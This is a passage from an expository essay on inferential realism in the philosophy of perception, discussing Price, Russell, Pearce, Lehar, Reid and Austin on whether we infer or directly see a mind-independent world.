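# Inferential realism about perception and what we can claim about a mind-independent world

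## What it means to infer an external world

Inferential realism is the view in the philosophy of perception that a world exists independently of our minds, that we never observe it, and that we infer it from experience. Experience here means how things seem to a perceiver, whether or not anything outside matches it. The mind-independent world is whatever exists, and is the way it is, whether or not anyone experiences it. Direct realists think we do observe this world, and that we perceive tables and trees without first being aware of a mental stand-in for them. Idealists think tables and trees are themselves mental, and sceptics doubt that we know anything about a mind-independent world. The dispute is old, and the words "direct" and "inference" have each acquired several meanings in it.

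### From a tomato to a belief

Suppose a woman looks at a tomato on her kitchen counter. Daylight strikes its skin, which absorbs most of the shorter wavelengths and reflects more of the longer ones. Some of the reflected light enters her eyes, where the cornea and lens focus it into a small upside-down image on each retina. Cells in the retina convert the light into electrical signals, which the optic nerves carry to the brain, and activity spreads through the visual cortex. She has an experience of something red, round and slightly bulgy within reach, and she comes to believe that there is a tomato on the counter.

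Psychologists call the tomato the distal object and the light on her retina the proximal stimulus. Vision works only from the proximal stimulus, which does not determine what the distal object is. A smaller tomato nearer the eye, a wax one or a good photograph could produce almost the same image. With the right drug, she might also have the experience when there was no tomato in the room, and if she knew about the drug, she might have the experience without believing a tomato was there.

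In a famous passage from his 1932 book *Perception*, the Oxford philosopher H. H. Price considers what he can doubt when he sees a tomato. He allows that he might be looking at painted wax or a reflection, or hallucinating, but finds he cannot doubt that a red, round, somewhat bulgy patch of colour is present to his consciousness (the passage is reproduced in the New World Encyclopedia's *H. H. Price*). He called such a thing a sense-datum. Price left open what sense-data are made of, but most philosophers who use the word mean a mental object that really has the colour or shape that something appears to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *sense data* explains that if a green tomato looks red because of a colour illusion, the sense-datum is red.

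Price's argument depends heavily on the step from "something looks red" to "something is red". A critic can reply that Price may be certain only that the tomato looks red to him, which could be true even if nothing red existed. Price answered that "looks red" either means "presents a red sense-datum" or merely hedges a guess about the tomato's real colour. The obvious problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Habberley Price*, is that it is unclear why those should be the only options.

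Intentionalists say that the woman's experience represents the world as containing something red and round, and that it can be accurate or inaccurate, much as a sentence can be true or false. Nothing in her mind has to be red, any more than the word "red" does. Naive realists, who are direct realists of a stricter kind, say that when she sees the tomato, the tomato itself is part of her experience. When someone hallucinates a tomato, there is no tomato to be part of the experience, so naive realists generally also accept disjunctivism, the view that seeing and hallucinating are different kinds of mental state even when the subject cannot tell them apart.

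### Senses of "direct"

The woman sees the tomato directly if she sees it without a go-between, but philosophers differ over what the go-between would be. The philosopher Jack Lyons, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* (revised in 2023), finds five different answers in the literature and remarks that it is often very hard to tell which one a given author intends.

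A perceptual belief is phenomenally direct if the perceiver does not deliberately base it on other beliefs. The woman simply finds herself believing that a tomato is there, without noticing a red patch and concluding that a tomato caused it. Lyons intends this standard to be easy to meet. The woman's belief can be phenomenally direct even if it rests on her experience and involves any amount of unconscious processing.

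A perceptual state is referentially direct if it represents an object, such as a tomato, without relying on any other representation. The classical empiricists, including John Locke, thought we could represent external objects only as the causes of our sensations. On their view, a person's thought about a tomato she sees would mean something like "whatever is producing this red".

Perceptual directness fails if a person perceives a tomato by perceiving something else. Lyons compares this to coming home and "seeing" that someone has broken in, when you actually see a smashed window and a gap where the television was. For a sense-datum theorist, all seeing is a bit like that, with the sense-datum in place of the window.

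Lyons uses the term "direct world-involvement" for the naive realist's claim that the tomato is literally part of the experience. On this view, the experience is a relation between the woman and the tomato, so a brain in a vat fed the same signals by a computer could not have it.

Epistemological directness concerns only justification. The woman's belief that a tomato is there is epistemologically direct if her justification for it does not depend on her justification for any other belief, such as a belief about her own experiences or the reliability of her eyes. Philosophers call this immediate justification.

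Three theories of experience combine with these senses as follows.

| Sense of "direct" | Sense-datum theory | Intentionalism | Naive realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal: she does not reason her way to the tomato | compatible | compatible | compatible |
| Referential: she represents it without first representing something else | usually incompatible | compatible | compatible |
| Perceptual: she perceives it without perceiving something else | incompatible | compatible | compatible |
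| World-involving: it is part of her experience | incompatible | incompatible | required |
| Epistemological: her belief in it has immediate justification | compatible | compatible | compatible |

A sense-datum theorist can say that a woman perceives a tomato only by way of an inner red patch and still hold that her belief in the tomato needs no support from other beliefs. Lyons explains that the theorist can treat the step from patch to tomato as unconscious processing, which does not require evidence for the resulting belief. A naive realist can hold that the tomato is part of the woman's experience and still deny that she is justified in believing it is there without further support. Suppose she has a twin who is hallucinating a tomato and cannot tell. Their mental states differ in kind, but both might support only the belief "either I am seeing a tomato or I am hallucinating one". Lyons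 concludes that no account of what perception is can settle by itself whether perceptual beliefs are justified. That seems right, and it means that an argument for or against sense-data cannot settle the debate about inferential realism on its own.

The table also explains some of the disagreement over labels. Many intentionalists call themselves direct realists because, on their view, the woman has a representation without being aware of it as an object. But she could be in the same state with no tomato in the room, which is why Lyons suggests that such theories are only "quasi-direct".

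Inferential realists reject world-involvement and immediate justification. They can accept phenomenal directness, so it is no objection to them that nobody consciously works out that there is a tomato on the counter. Inferential realism is not quite the same view as indirect realism, which holds that we perceive external objects by being aware of something mental that stands in for them. Inferential realists say the woman has an experience and infers that the tomato is there, but they don't have to say she is aware of a mental object.

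### Senses of "inference"

In ordinary use, an inference is conscious reasoning whose premises you could state if someone asked. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), you come down in the morning to breadcrumbs, an open jar of jam and an empty milk carton, and you conclude that a housemate got hungry in the night.

Vision scientists often use "inference" to mean a computation in the nervous system that goes from evidence to estimate without the person reasoning. Philosophers call this subpersonal inference. The idea owes most to the nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who proposed that what we perceive is the conclusion of an unconscious inductive inference from sensory stimulation. Kiefer (2017) points out in *Literal Perceptual Inference* that Helmholtz himself questioned whether "conclusion" applied to perception in the same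 sense as it applies to conscious reasoning. Kiefer thinks it does. Paul Boghossian, whose subject is deliberate reasoning, requires a thinker who takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason, and it is not obvious that anything in the visual cortex does this.

Epistemologists also call a belief inferential when its justification depends on the justification of another belief, even if no process of inference took place. Suppose the woman believes that her husband has been to the market because there is a tomato on the counter and there was none at breakfast. She may never have reasoned through the steps, but if she had no justification for believing the tomato was there, she would have none for believing he had been to the market. Lyons says directly that this kind of dependence does not imply explicit inference.

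Much of the dispute over inferential realism comes from confusing these senses. A critic confuses dependence with conscious reasoning if he argues that, because the woman does no reasoning about red patches, her belief in the tomato doesn't depend on beliefs about how things appear to her. Lyons notes that the philosophers who base our beliefs about objects on beliefs about appearances surely never thought anyone reasoned this way explicitly. Price also guarded against this confusion when he criticised a causal theory on which perceiving is fundamentally inferring a cause from its effect. To be fair to the theory's defenders, he took them to mean that we make such inferences at first and that habit later makes them automatic.

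A defender of inferential realism can make the opposite mistake by arguing that the external world is an inference because vision science has shown that the brain infers the tomato. The brain's computation runs from the proximal stimulus to an experience, while the inference that matters to inferential realism runs from the experience to the tomato. A person whose brain performs the computation might therefore still have immediate justification for her beliefs about everything she sees. To show that her justification depends on inference, the defender needs a further premise about how unconscious processing affects the justification of the beliefs it produces.

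Price held that the most basic kind of perceiving involves no inference in the sense of a mental act. We don't weigh evidence but just accept that the thing is there, as a drunk may accept a large pink rabbit. Yet he also held that the existence of a visual or tactual sense-datum is prima facie evidence for a material thing to which it belongs. He took this principle to be evident and not to rest on anything more basic. Such evidence can add up to rational belief, though never to absolute certainty.

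### Kinds of inference, and Bayes' rule

In a deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. An induction relies on observed frequencies. For example, if 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, one may infer that she speaks both. In an abduction, one accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do, as in the breadcrumbs example.

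Philosophers who infer that an external world exists mostly rely on abduction, because deduction and induction both run into problems. René Descartes tried deduction, arguing from the perfection of God to the truth of whatever we perceive clearly and distinctly, but his theology has persuaded few people since. David Hume raised a difficulty for induction. To learn from frequencies that tomatoes go with tomato-experiences, a perceiver would have to observe how often the two occur together, which requires observing the tomatoes whose existence she is trying to establish. Abduction allows a reasoner to posit something nobody has observed. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each proposed an undiscovered planet as the best explanation, and astronomers soon found Neptune. J. J. Thomson's argument that cathode rays consist of negatively charged particles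 is a closer parallel, because an inferential realist does not expect anyone to confirm the external world by observing it directly, as astronomers did with Neptune.

Bayes' rule gives the comparison of hypotheses a mathematical form. Take two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and some evidence E:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

P(H₁ | E) is the probability of H₁ given the evidence, and P(E | H₁) is the probability of the evidence if H₁ is true. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, uses the example of a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test is positive for 90 per cent of the sick and 30 per cent of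 the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. A patient with a positive result therefore has odds of 3 to 4 of being sick, or a probability of about 43 per cent. Counting patients gives the same answer, because in a group of 100, 18 of the 20 sick patients and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive, so 18 of the 42 who test positive are sick.

The woman can treat her tomato the same way. If she presses it and it gives, that is far more probable if the tomato is ripe than if it is wax, so the odds shift towards a ripe tomato. Looking harder from across the room does much less, since good wax looks much the same. A sceptical hypothesis is an extreme version of the wax one. If it were true, for instance if she were a brain in a vat, all her experiences would be just as they are but her ordinary beliefs would be false. The real-world hypothesis is that lasting objects in space cause our experiences.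 If a sceptic tailors the vat story to predict her experiences as well as the real-world hypothesis does, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence leaves the odds unchanged, so any preference between the hypotheses has to come from the prior odds.

### Who holds which view

David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the most recent large survey of philosophers' opinions in 2020, and it drew 1,785 responses. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 79.5 per cent of the 1,764 who answered the question about the external world accepted or leaned toward non-sceptical realism, compared with 6.6 per cent for idealism and 5.4 per cent for scepticism. These figures include people who endorsed more than one view.

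Respondents agreed much less about perceptual experience. Of the 1,323 who answered, 39.3 per cent chose representationalism (also called intentionalism), 15.6 per cent disjunctivism, and 5.0 per cent sense-datum theory. Another 15.1 per cent chose qualia theory, roughly the view that experiences have felt qualities beyond anything they represent, and about a third gave some other answer. A further 462 respondents skipped the question or said they did not know the issue well enough, compared with 21 for the question about the external world.

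The survey did not offer inferential realism as an option. Its results therefore don't distinguish philosophers who chose non-sceptical realism because they think they see a tomato directly from those who chose it because they think the tomato best explains their experience. Sense-datum theory received very little support, though Howard Robinson and others still defend it. *A Theory of Sense Data* (2024) attributes its unpopularity more to sociology than to philosophical wisdom. If Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt (2025) are right in *Scientific or naïve?* that direct and indirect realism both capture ideas people have about vision before they learn any science, neither side can safely claim common sense for itself.

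## Inferential realism: the external world as a hypothesis

Bertrand Russell defended versions of inferential realism for much of his life, changing the details several times. In his 1912 chapter *The Existence of Matter*, he began much as Price later did with the tomato. He could doubt that the table in front of him existed, but not that a brown colour appeared to him, and he thought this was just as certain in dreams. He did not think it certain that a lasting person saw the colour. He then asked whether such appearances are signs of anything else. He conceded that nobody can prove that they are, since there is no contradiction in supposing that life is one long dream, but he thought physical objects were the simpler hypothesis.

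Russell called our belief in tables instinctive. We find it in ourselves as soon as we begin to reflect, and he did not think that anyone acquires it by forming a hypothesis. The hypothesis comes in later, when someone asks whether to keep the belief.

Russell went further in *An Outline of Philosophy* (1927). His target was the behaviourist psychologist John Watson, who wanted to report what rats did in mazes without saying anything about minds. Russell replied that people watching the same rat from different places receive different light and so have different "percepts", his word for what each of them is aware of. He held that observers know their own percepts best, and that inferring the rat's movements from them is almost as long and difficult as inferring the rat's mind. When Russell told his three-year-old son that Jupiter was larger than the earth, the boy insisted that his father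 must mean some other Jupiter, because the one he could see was obviously small. Russell thought that adults, who have learned to treat planets as things they infer, should treat rats the same way.

Russell also explained why he was more certain of percepts than of physical objects such as planets. A lamp on a tall building could produce nearly the same stimulus as Jupiter, and a blow on the nose can make a person see stars. She is therefore less likely to be wrong if she makes a claim only about the surface of her eye instead of the planet, and less likely still if she makes one only about her optic nerve. Russell said the risk of error disappears only when she claims just that a certain sort of event is happening in her brain. This will surprise anyone who thinks she knows nothing about her brain, and it depends on Russell's further view that percepts are in the brain.

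### The world as a simulation

David Pearce, a British philosopher best known for arguing that we should use biotechnology to abolish suffering, calls himself an inferential realist about perception (Pearce, 2015). He rejects both direct and indirect perceptual realism as folk theories. On his account, a person's brain runs a simulation that includes everything she would ordinarily call her surroundings, from the sky to her own body. Signals from her sense organs constrain the simulation while she is awake but largely stop doing so when she dreams.

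Pearce (2020), in *10 Ways Perception Distorts Reality*, writes that the local environment "partially selects" a person's brain states. When a woman looks at a tomato, the light from it triggers a state her brain could already produce, rather than carrying redness into her head. The same state could occur in a dream. The husband she sees is also a figure in her simulation. Pearce calls such figures zombies because they have no experiences of their own. When she is awake, the figure stands in for a man who does have experiences, but she has to infer his existence too. Pearce describes mind-independent reality as a speculative metaphysical inference, though a strong one.

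In *Consciousness as reality-modeling and world-simulation*, the Finnish neuroscientist Antti Revonsuo and his co-authors trace the comparison with dreaming to a 1991 paper by Rodolfo Llinás and Denis Paré, who argued that dreaming and waking consciousness share a mechanism in the thalamus and cortex, and that sensory signals modulate it only during waking. Revonsuo developed this into the claim that consciousness is a virtual reality in the brain, with a virtual self at the centre of a virtual place. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger added an explanation of why it does not seem virtual. He calls the brain's model transparent, meaning that the person who has it takes it for the world itself.

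Revonsuo starts from the finding that during rapid eye movement sleep, people regularly have complex experiences much like waking ones, although they are not perceiving or acting on their environment. Complex experience therefore does not require interaction with the environment at the time. Revonsuo then argues that waking experience is the same biological phenomenon with different causes, so a waking person also experiences a simulation. The evidence from sleep supports the first conclusion well, but the second needs the premise that experiences so alike are of the same kind, which disjunctivists deny. Revonsuo and his co-authors say that dreaming refutes any theory on which consciousness consists in relations to the outside world. They are right about theories that cover all consciousness, but a naive realist who says only that *seeing* a tomato is a relation to a tomato can accept all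 the findings from sleep research, because a dreamer is not seeing a tomato.

Revonsuo is not a sceptic. In an interview with Bright in *Dreaming, Consciousness and Virtual Reality*, he counts dreaming as an altered state of consciousness because it temporarily misrepresents reality. That definition makes sense only if ordinary waking experience usually represents reality more accurately.

### Lehar's skull

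In *Gestalt isomorphism and the primacy of subjective conscious experience*, the vision researcher Steven Lehar (2003) draws a strange consequence from this view. He asks readers to consider the paper in their hands. He argues that they cannot experience the physical paper directly, only the information at the retina or at some later stage of processing. Yet the page appears to be out in front of them. Lehar concludes that the page, the hands and the room, as the reader experiences them, are parts of a spatial model inside the brain.

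The head that the reader sees in the mirror and feels with her fingers is also part of the model, a miniature copy of the physical head that contains the whole model. The inner surface of her physical skull lies beyond the farthest things she perceives in every direction, whether those are the walls of the room or the dome of the sky. Lehar reports that many colleagues find it trivially obvious that everything they perceive is in some sense inside their heads, but object vehemently when he puts it this way. He thinks the two statements are logically identical. In a cartoon dialogue by Lehar that Qualia Computing (2022) reproduced, one speaker protests that his head is right here and everything else is out there, but that is how things would seem if both were parts of the model.

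Lehar adds that the claim about the skull is true only topologically. The skull encloses the model, but the model need not be a miniature scene with its sky next to the bone. This qualification matters because "beyond the sky" ordinarily means a direction in which one could travel, and a person who flew up through the clouds would not reach their own skull.

In *Is the World in the Brain, or the Brain in the World?*, Velmans starts from similar facts but draws the opposite conclusion. He agrees that the brain encodes information about the world, but says that the world appears outside the brain, an effect he calls perceptual projection. He concludes that the skull is where it seems to be. He had earlier compared the brain to a videotape, which stores a moving scene as magnetic patterns that are not laid out like the scene. Lehar objects that the tape resembles the images only in its information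 content.

That objection seems weak, since Lehar's own argument requires only information content. He relies on Georg Elias Müller's 1896 principle that an experience cannot contain more information than the brain state that encodes it. A videotape satisfies that principle without being a picture. The principle therefore supports the claim that the brain represents a scene in as much detail as we experience, but not the claim that it does so with a solid model. Lehar acknowledges that nobody has identified a plausible neural mechanism for producing such a model. An inferential realist can leave the question to neuroscience, because the inference from the experience to the tomato is the same whatever format the brain uses.

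### No inner seeing

Lehar calls his view indirect realism. The Qualia Research Institute (QRI), which counts him among its intellectual ancestors, treats "inferential realism" as another name for it, but Pearce rightly distinguishes the two.

On the sense-datum theory, the woman sees the tomato by being aware of a red patch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "veil of perception" between us and external objects. C. D. Broad, whom Lehar quotes, thought sense-data were peculiar, non-physical particulars, but he saw no reason to call them states of mind either. Lehar complained that science could not examine such things even in principle.

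An inferential realist can do without both the red patch and the act of being aware of it. The woman's experience is a state she is in, as having a headache is, rather than something she looks at. From that experience she can infer that there is a tomato. She does not thereby see the tomato indirectly, just as Adams and Leverrier had not indirectly seen Neptune when they inferred that it was there. Doing without an inner object of awareness also avoids a regress. If seeing a tomato required someone inside the head to look at a picture of it, we would then have to explain how that inner viewer sees the picture.

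Some of the disagreement about whether we perceive the world is only about words. Pearce says that you don't perceive the environment. In ordinary use, though, a woman perceives a tomato if it causes her experience in the right way, and Pearce does not deny that tomatoes cause waking people's experiences in this way. Russell thought it "largely a verbal question" whether we primarily know our own perceptions, and he was willing to say that we know external objects from the start. He cared about how accurately we know them. People who agree on how to use "perceive" can still disagree about world-involvement and immediate justification.

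The metaphors can also reintroduce the idea of an inner viewer. In Lehar's dialogue, the world you see around you is "the picture in your brain". If that means you see the picture, it is the sense-datum theory with sense-data located in the cortex. "Simulation" is a safer word, as long as it isn't taken to imply that someone is watching the simulation.

### What depends on quantum theory

Pearce's inferential realism mostly doesn't depend on his unusual views about quantum mechanics. When Vinding asked him about consciousness in *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*, Pearce gave inferential realism and physicalism as two of his background assumptions. He introduced his conjecture about quantum effects only later, to explain how the brain binds colours, shapes and movements into whole objects and a single scene.

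Several of his reasons for inferential realism have nothing to do with quantum theory, and a physicist in 1890 could have accepted them. One is that dreams can present a whole world when no such world exists outside them. Another is that, strictly speaking, he says, a person's consciousness is her only empirical evidence, and everything beyond it, including other people's experiences, is theory.

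One of his arguments does depend on it. According to quantum mechanics, a system can be in a superposition, a combination of states that ordinarily exclude one another. On the interpretation Pearce favours, superpositions never collapse into a single state, yet nobody has seen a cat that was both alive and dead. He concludes that the definite, classical-looking world belongs to the brain's simulation, and he has claimed that a realistic interpretation of quantum theory allows only inferential realism. That claim is too strong, because the cat could be as definite as it looks on other realistic theories. On theories in which the wavefunction collapses, superpositions of whole cats do not last, and on pilot-wave theories particles always have definite positions.

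The conjecture about binding is even more speculative. Pearce proposes that superpositions of neurons give experience its unity, and he admits that the idea is intuitively "nuts", because such states would last less than a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). He wants physicists to test it by interferometry. If the test refuted the conjecture, he would lose his explanation of binding but could keep his inferential realism.

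### Russell's argument from physics

Russell (1940) gives the best-known argument for distrusting the apparent world in a few lines of *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth*. He says that we all start from naive realism, "the doctrine that things are what they seem", and so believe that grass is green, stones are hard and snow is cold. Keller and Westphal (2015), in *What Does Russell's Argument Against Naive Realism Prove?*, take him to mean that qualities such as colour and sweetness belong to the objects themselves, which a person can believe while admitting that there are illusions. This differs somewhat from contemporary naive realism, which holds that a tomato is part of the experience of seeing it.

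Russell's first premise is that naive realism leads to physics. Scientists begin by trusting what they see. They watch things fall and read thermometers, and eventually arrive at a theory of matter and light.

His second premise is that "physics, if true, shows that naive realism is false". Physics, in which Russell includes physiology, describes perceiving as an event at the end of a long causal chain that starts from the object. He thinks this event is unlikely to resemble the object except in very abstract ways. The greenness of grass, as physics describes it, is very different from the greenness we experience. On this account, a person who thinks she is observing a stone is really observing the stone's effects on her.

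Writing N for naive realism and P for physics, the argument is:

1. N → P
2. P → ¬N
3. Therefore N → ¬N
4. Therefore ¬N

The last step is valid because a claim that implies its own falsehood cannot be true. Keller and Westphal distinguish five versions of the argument.

| Version | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | If naive realism is true, physics is true | If physics is true, naive realism is false | Naive realism is false, by reductio |
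| B | Same as A | Same as A | Naive realism is false, without using reductio |
| C | Naive realism "leads to" physics | Physics shows that naive realism is false | Naive realism is false and the causal theory of perception is true |
| D | Naive realism is the historical ancestor of physics | Physics implies that naive realism is false | Nothing follows |
| E | If physics is true, naive realism is true | If physics is true, naive realism is false | Physics is false |

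Version C is Russell's own loose wording. Version D comes from Hiram McLendon, who objected in 1956 that "leads to" is ambiguous. Naive realism may lead to physics historically, because physicists started out as naive realists, or logically, because physics follows from it. Russell needs the logical sense to get his contradiction, but only the historical one is plausible. In a later book, he said that physicists *historically* started from naive realism. Keller and Westphal agree with McLendon. They add that Russell later tried to close the gap with postulates, such as that a continuous causal chain connects any cause to a later effect, but they accept none of them.

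McLendon's objection shows only that naive realism does not refute itself. Anyone who accepts physics can still drop the first premise and argue directly that physics is true, that naive realism is false if physics is true, and hence that naive realism is false. Similarly, we reject alchemy because we accept chemistry, which developed from it, not because alchemy implies its own falsehood. The shorter argument does need an independent reason to believe physics.

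Version E, which Westphal accepts and Keller does not, puts that reason in doubt. The case for its first premise is that physics depends on observations being true. If Charles's law is true, someone must have observed that gases expand when heated, and even to read "5" and not "6" on a dial, a physicist has to detect the edge between black and white. The premise still seems too strong. The difference between black and white in the physicist's experience has to track a difference in the dial, but the blackness she experiences doesn't have to be in the ink. Keller instead rejects Russell's second premise, holding that physics and naive realism are compatible.

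### Whether the evidence undermines itself

A more general objection lies behind version E. Lehar's argument began with a retina, and Russell's with a causal chain that ends in the brain. We know about retinas and brains only by looking at them, often through instruments we also have to look at. If we never observe the external world, nobody has ever observed a retina, so rejecting the view that we perceive the world directly seems to remove the evidence against that view as well.

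Russell (1915) put the difficulty forcefully in *The Ultimate Constituents of Matter*. Light leaves the sun, travels for about eight minutes and disturbs first the eye, then the optic nerve and then the brain. The experience of seeing the sun comes last in this series, yet such experiences are our whole reason for believing in the sun, the light and the optic nerve. Anything that discredits seeing as a source of knowledge therefore discredits physics and physiology too.

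The simplest form of the objection rests on confusing inferred knowledge with bad knowledge. According to inferential realism, a physiologist can be right about the retina even though she infers its existence. Russell accepted this consequence in 1927, writing that we know no more about our eyes than about the trees and clouds we see with them. The objection succeeds only if the inference from experience to external things is a poor one. But inferential realists still have to explain how they may use physiology before they have justified that inference, and there are three common ways to do so.

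In 1915 Russell answered by treating the physiology as part of a reductio. Suppose that things are just as they seem. Then the physiologist's observations are correct, and they show that what we see depends on our nerves in ways that conflict with the supposition. Someone who argues like this takes the physiology from her opponent's assumptions, so she need not believe it herself, but she also cannot use it afterwards to support her own view. At best she has shown that a set of common-sense beliefs is inconsistent, and Russell admitted that this does not tell us which belief to give up. He himself concluded that what we see *is* physical and outside the mind, and gave up the belief that it goes on existing when nobody is looking. A direct realist can also deny that her view commits her to all of the physiology. The physiologist generalises from what she sees and posits light waves, and a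 person can trust her eyes without accepting every such step.

Russell poses a dilemma in the same 1927 text (available on Project Gutenberg) in which he criticises Watson. If physics is not broadly true, we know nothing about how matter moves, because physics is the most careful study of matter we have. If it is broadly true, our perceptions are partly subjective, and Watson has to infer the existence of his rats from his perceptions. The claim that we would know nothing about how matter moves if physics were false is weak, because people knew that rats ran along passages long before anyone had a decent theory of light.

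The second approach is to bootstrap. A person begins by trusting her senses, uses them to do science, and then uses the science to find out when her senses can be trusted. She can correct real mistakes this way. While taking large doses of quinine, Russell heard his nurse rustle a newspaper and thought she was spilling a scuttle of coals on the floor. Other perceptions can expose such a mistake, and physiology can explain it. But a person could also use this method to endorse an unreliable source, as when a man asks his fortune-teller whether she is reliable. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examined whether anyone can justify trusting a source of belief while relying on it, and described his results as mixed but mostly optimistic. His optimism is easiest to accept if a person's senses can justify her beliefs before she has any reason to think them reliable. Inferential realists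 deny this because they hold that beliefs about external things always need support from elsewhere, so bootstrapping suits their opponents better.

Coherence is a better fit for inferential realism. In 1912 Russell said that we can have no reason to reject an instinctive belief except that it clashes with others, so a harmonious system of such beliefs becomes worth accepting. An inferential realist can extend this to the whole story about tomatoes, light, retinas and brains. Physiology is then part of the hypothesis she infers, and she does not need it as evidence beforehand. If the hypothesis is true, she should have experiences caused by things she cannot observe, and should have to work out what those things are, which is the situation she is in. This answers the charge that inferential realism refutes itself. It does not show that the hypothesis is true, because a sufficiently detailed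 dream could be just as coherent, and Russell admitted that his argument was "less strong than we could wish".

To be coherent, inferential realists also can't start their argument from physical objects whose existence they say we infer. Pearce writes of "skull-bound" minds, and Lehar puts a skull around the sky, but on their own view the skull is as much an inference as the tomato, so its existence can only be a conclusion of the argument.

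## Direct realism: seeing the world itself

Direct realists think that inferential realists have created their own problem. If a woman directly sees the tomato on her counter, then physiologists directly see retinas, and nobody needs an argument to get from experience to the external world. To defend this position, direct realists have attacked theories that put something mental between the woman and the tomato. They have also developed two different accounts of what seeing the tomato is. Many add that theirs is the common-sense view and that we should accept it until someone refutes it.

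### Reid's charge

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, became famous for attacking the "theory of ideas", which he had once believed. He found the theory in Descartes and Locke, who held that the mind is immediately aware only of its own ideas. At first Reid even accepted George Berkeley's conclusion that matter does not exist. When he noticed further consequences that bothered him more than the absence of a material world, he asked what evidence he had for the theory and decided he had none.

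Reid argued that the theory inevitably leads to scepticism. If the woman is aware only of ideas, she can compare one idea with another but never an idea with a tomato. She therefore can't check whether her ideas resemble tomatoes, or whether tomatoes cause them. Reid treated this as a reductio, because we have much better reason to believe in tomatoes than in a philosophical theory on which nobody knows about them.

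Hume's argument that we perceive only images in the mind takes up a single sentence, as French and Phillips (2023) point out in *Naïve Realism, the Slightest Philosophy, and the Slightest Science*. He argues that the table we see seems to shrink as we move away, but the real table does not change, so only an image of it was present to the mind. Reid answered in 1785 with geometry. An object's apparent size depends on the angle it takes up at the eye, and a table one metre wide takes up about 28 degrees from two metres away and about 14 degrees from four. The apparent shrinking is therefore what we should expect if we see the real table. Reid's reply seems right, but it doesn't explain hallucinations, in which there is no table to see.

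Reid also accused sceptics of favouritism because they doubt their senses but trust their reasoning, although reason and perception, as he put it, "came both out of the same shop". Inferential realists seem to do something similar when they take for granted how things seem but demand an argument that the tomato exists. They can answer, with Russell, that a person is less likely to be wrong when she claims only that something looks red. But it isn't obvious that a belief needs support from a safer one just because it is riskier.

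Inferential realists still face Reid's charge of scepticism, even if they do without the inner objects he attacked. Michael Huemer, a contemporary direct realist, argues that representative realism (another name for indirect realism) is "tied ineluctably to skepticism", in the words of a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Inferential realists face the same threat because, on their view, the woman could have all the same evidence with no tomato there. However, scepticism follows only if the inference to the tomato is bad. Reid's main evidence that such inferences are bad was that Descartes, Malebranche and Locke had tried and failed to prove that a material world exists, but an inferential realist who relies on abduction does not claim to have a proof.

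### Austin on ordinary words

J. L. Austin argued in *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962), a set of lectures published after his death, that philosophers had arrived at sense-data by misusing ordinary words such as "directly". We might say that someone who watched a procession through a periscope saw it indirectly, and "directly" gets its meaning from that sort of contrast. Austin thought that philosophers who say we never see tables directly have dropped the contrast without supplying another.

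This complaint also applies to direct realists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) lists Austin as a dissenter from the use of "direct" to describe our ordinary conception of experience, and he explicitly denied that he was arguing for realism. Lyons's five senses of "direct" partly answer the complaint, since each has a definite opposite.

Austin also attacked the assumption that two things we can't tell apart must be of the same kind, since a bar of soap can look just like a lemon. Disjunctivists have since used this example to argue that seeing and hallucinating may differ in kind.

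Austin's example of a pig causes more difficulty for inferential realists. Buckets of pig food, grunting noises and a smell are evidence that there is a pig nearby. But if the pig then comes into plain view, Austin said, we can just see that it is a pig, and its appearance is not further evidence. An inferential realist has to say that we still have only evidence, though of a better sort.

Austin is right that nobody would talk like that, but a remark can be odd and still be true, as Paul Grice argued in 1961 about remarks such as "that looks red to me". We usually say such things only when there is some doubt about the colour, so saying one of a postbox in broad daylight would be strange but not false. Similarly, our belief in the pig might depend all along on how things look, even if we reserve the word "evidence" for cases in which there is something to find out. So although Austin's example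 shows that we don't feel we are relying on evidence, our justification may still depend on it.

### What attention finds

Suppose the woman tries to attend to her experience of the tomato rather than to the tomato itself. She finds redness, roundness and a shine near the stalk, which all seem to be features of the tomato. G. E. Moore noticed in 1903 that a sensation of blue seems to vanish in this way when we try to inspect it. Gilbert Harman and other intentionalists later used the observation against sense-data. P. F. Strawson made a similar point by imagining that someone asks you to describe your visual experience. You would naturally start with the setting sun, the elms and the deer on the grass, not with coloured patches.

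Philosophers call this the transparency of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into two claims: that introspection reveals the mind-independent objects of an experience, and that it reveals no features of anything else. Blurred vision is a problem for the second claim. If you take off your glasses in front of a snow-covered churchyard, your experience changes a great deal, but the churchyard doesn't seem to change. Michael Tye replies that a blurred experience simply contains less information about where the edges of things are.

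The claim that introspection reveals *mind-independent* objects is also too strong. A woman hallucinating a tomato could try the same exercise and would also find redness that seemed to belong to a tomato. She therefore can't tell by attending to her experience whether what she finds exists outside her mind. Metzinger would expect a good simulation to seem like this. Transparency is some evidence against sense-data, at least if people are supposed to be able to notice them. It is hardly evidence against inferential realism, which predicts the same result.

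### The tomato as part of the experience

In *What is the Problem of Perception?*, Crane describes our experience as having a sense of "openness to the world", in which seeing a tomato strikes us as a relation between ourselves and the tomato. Naive realists take this at face value and say that seeing the tomato is such a relation. French and Phillips compare an experience to a car crashing into a wall. The car and the wall are constituents of the crash, which could not have happened without them, and the tomato is a constituent of the experience of seeing it in the same sense.

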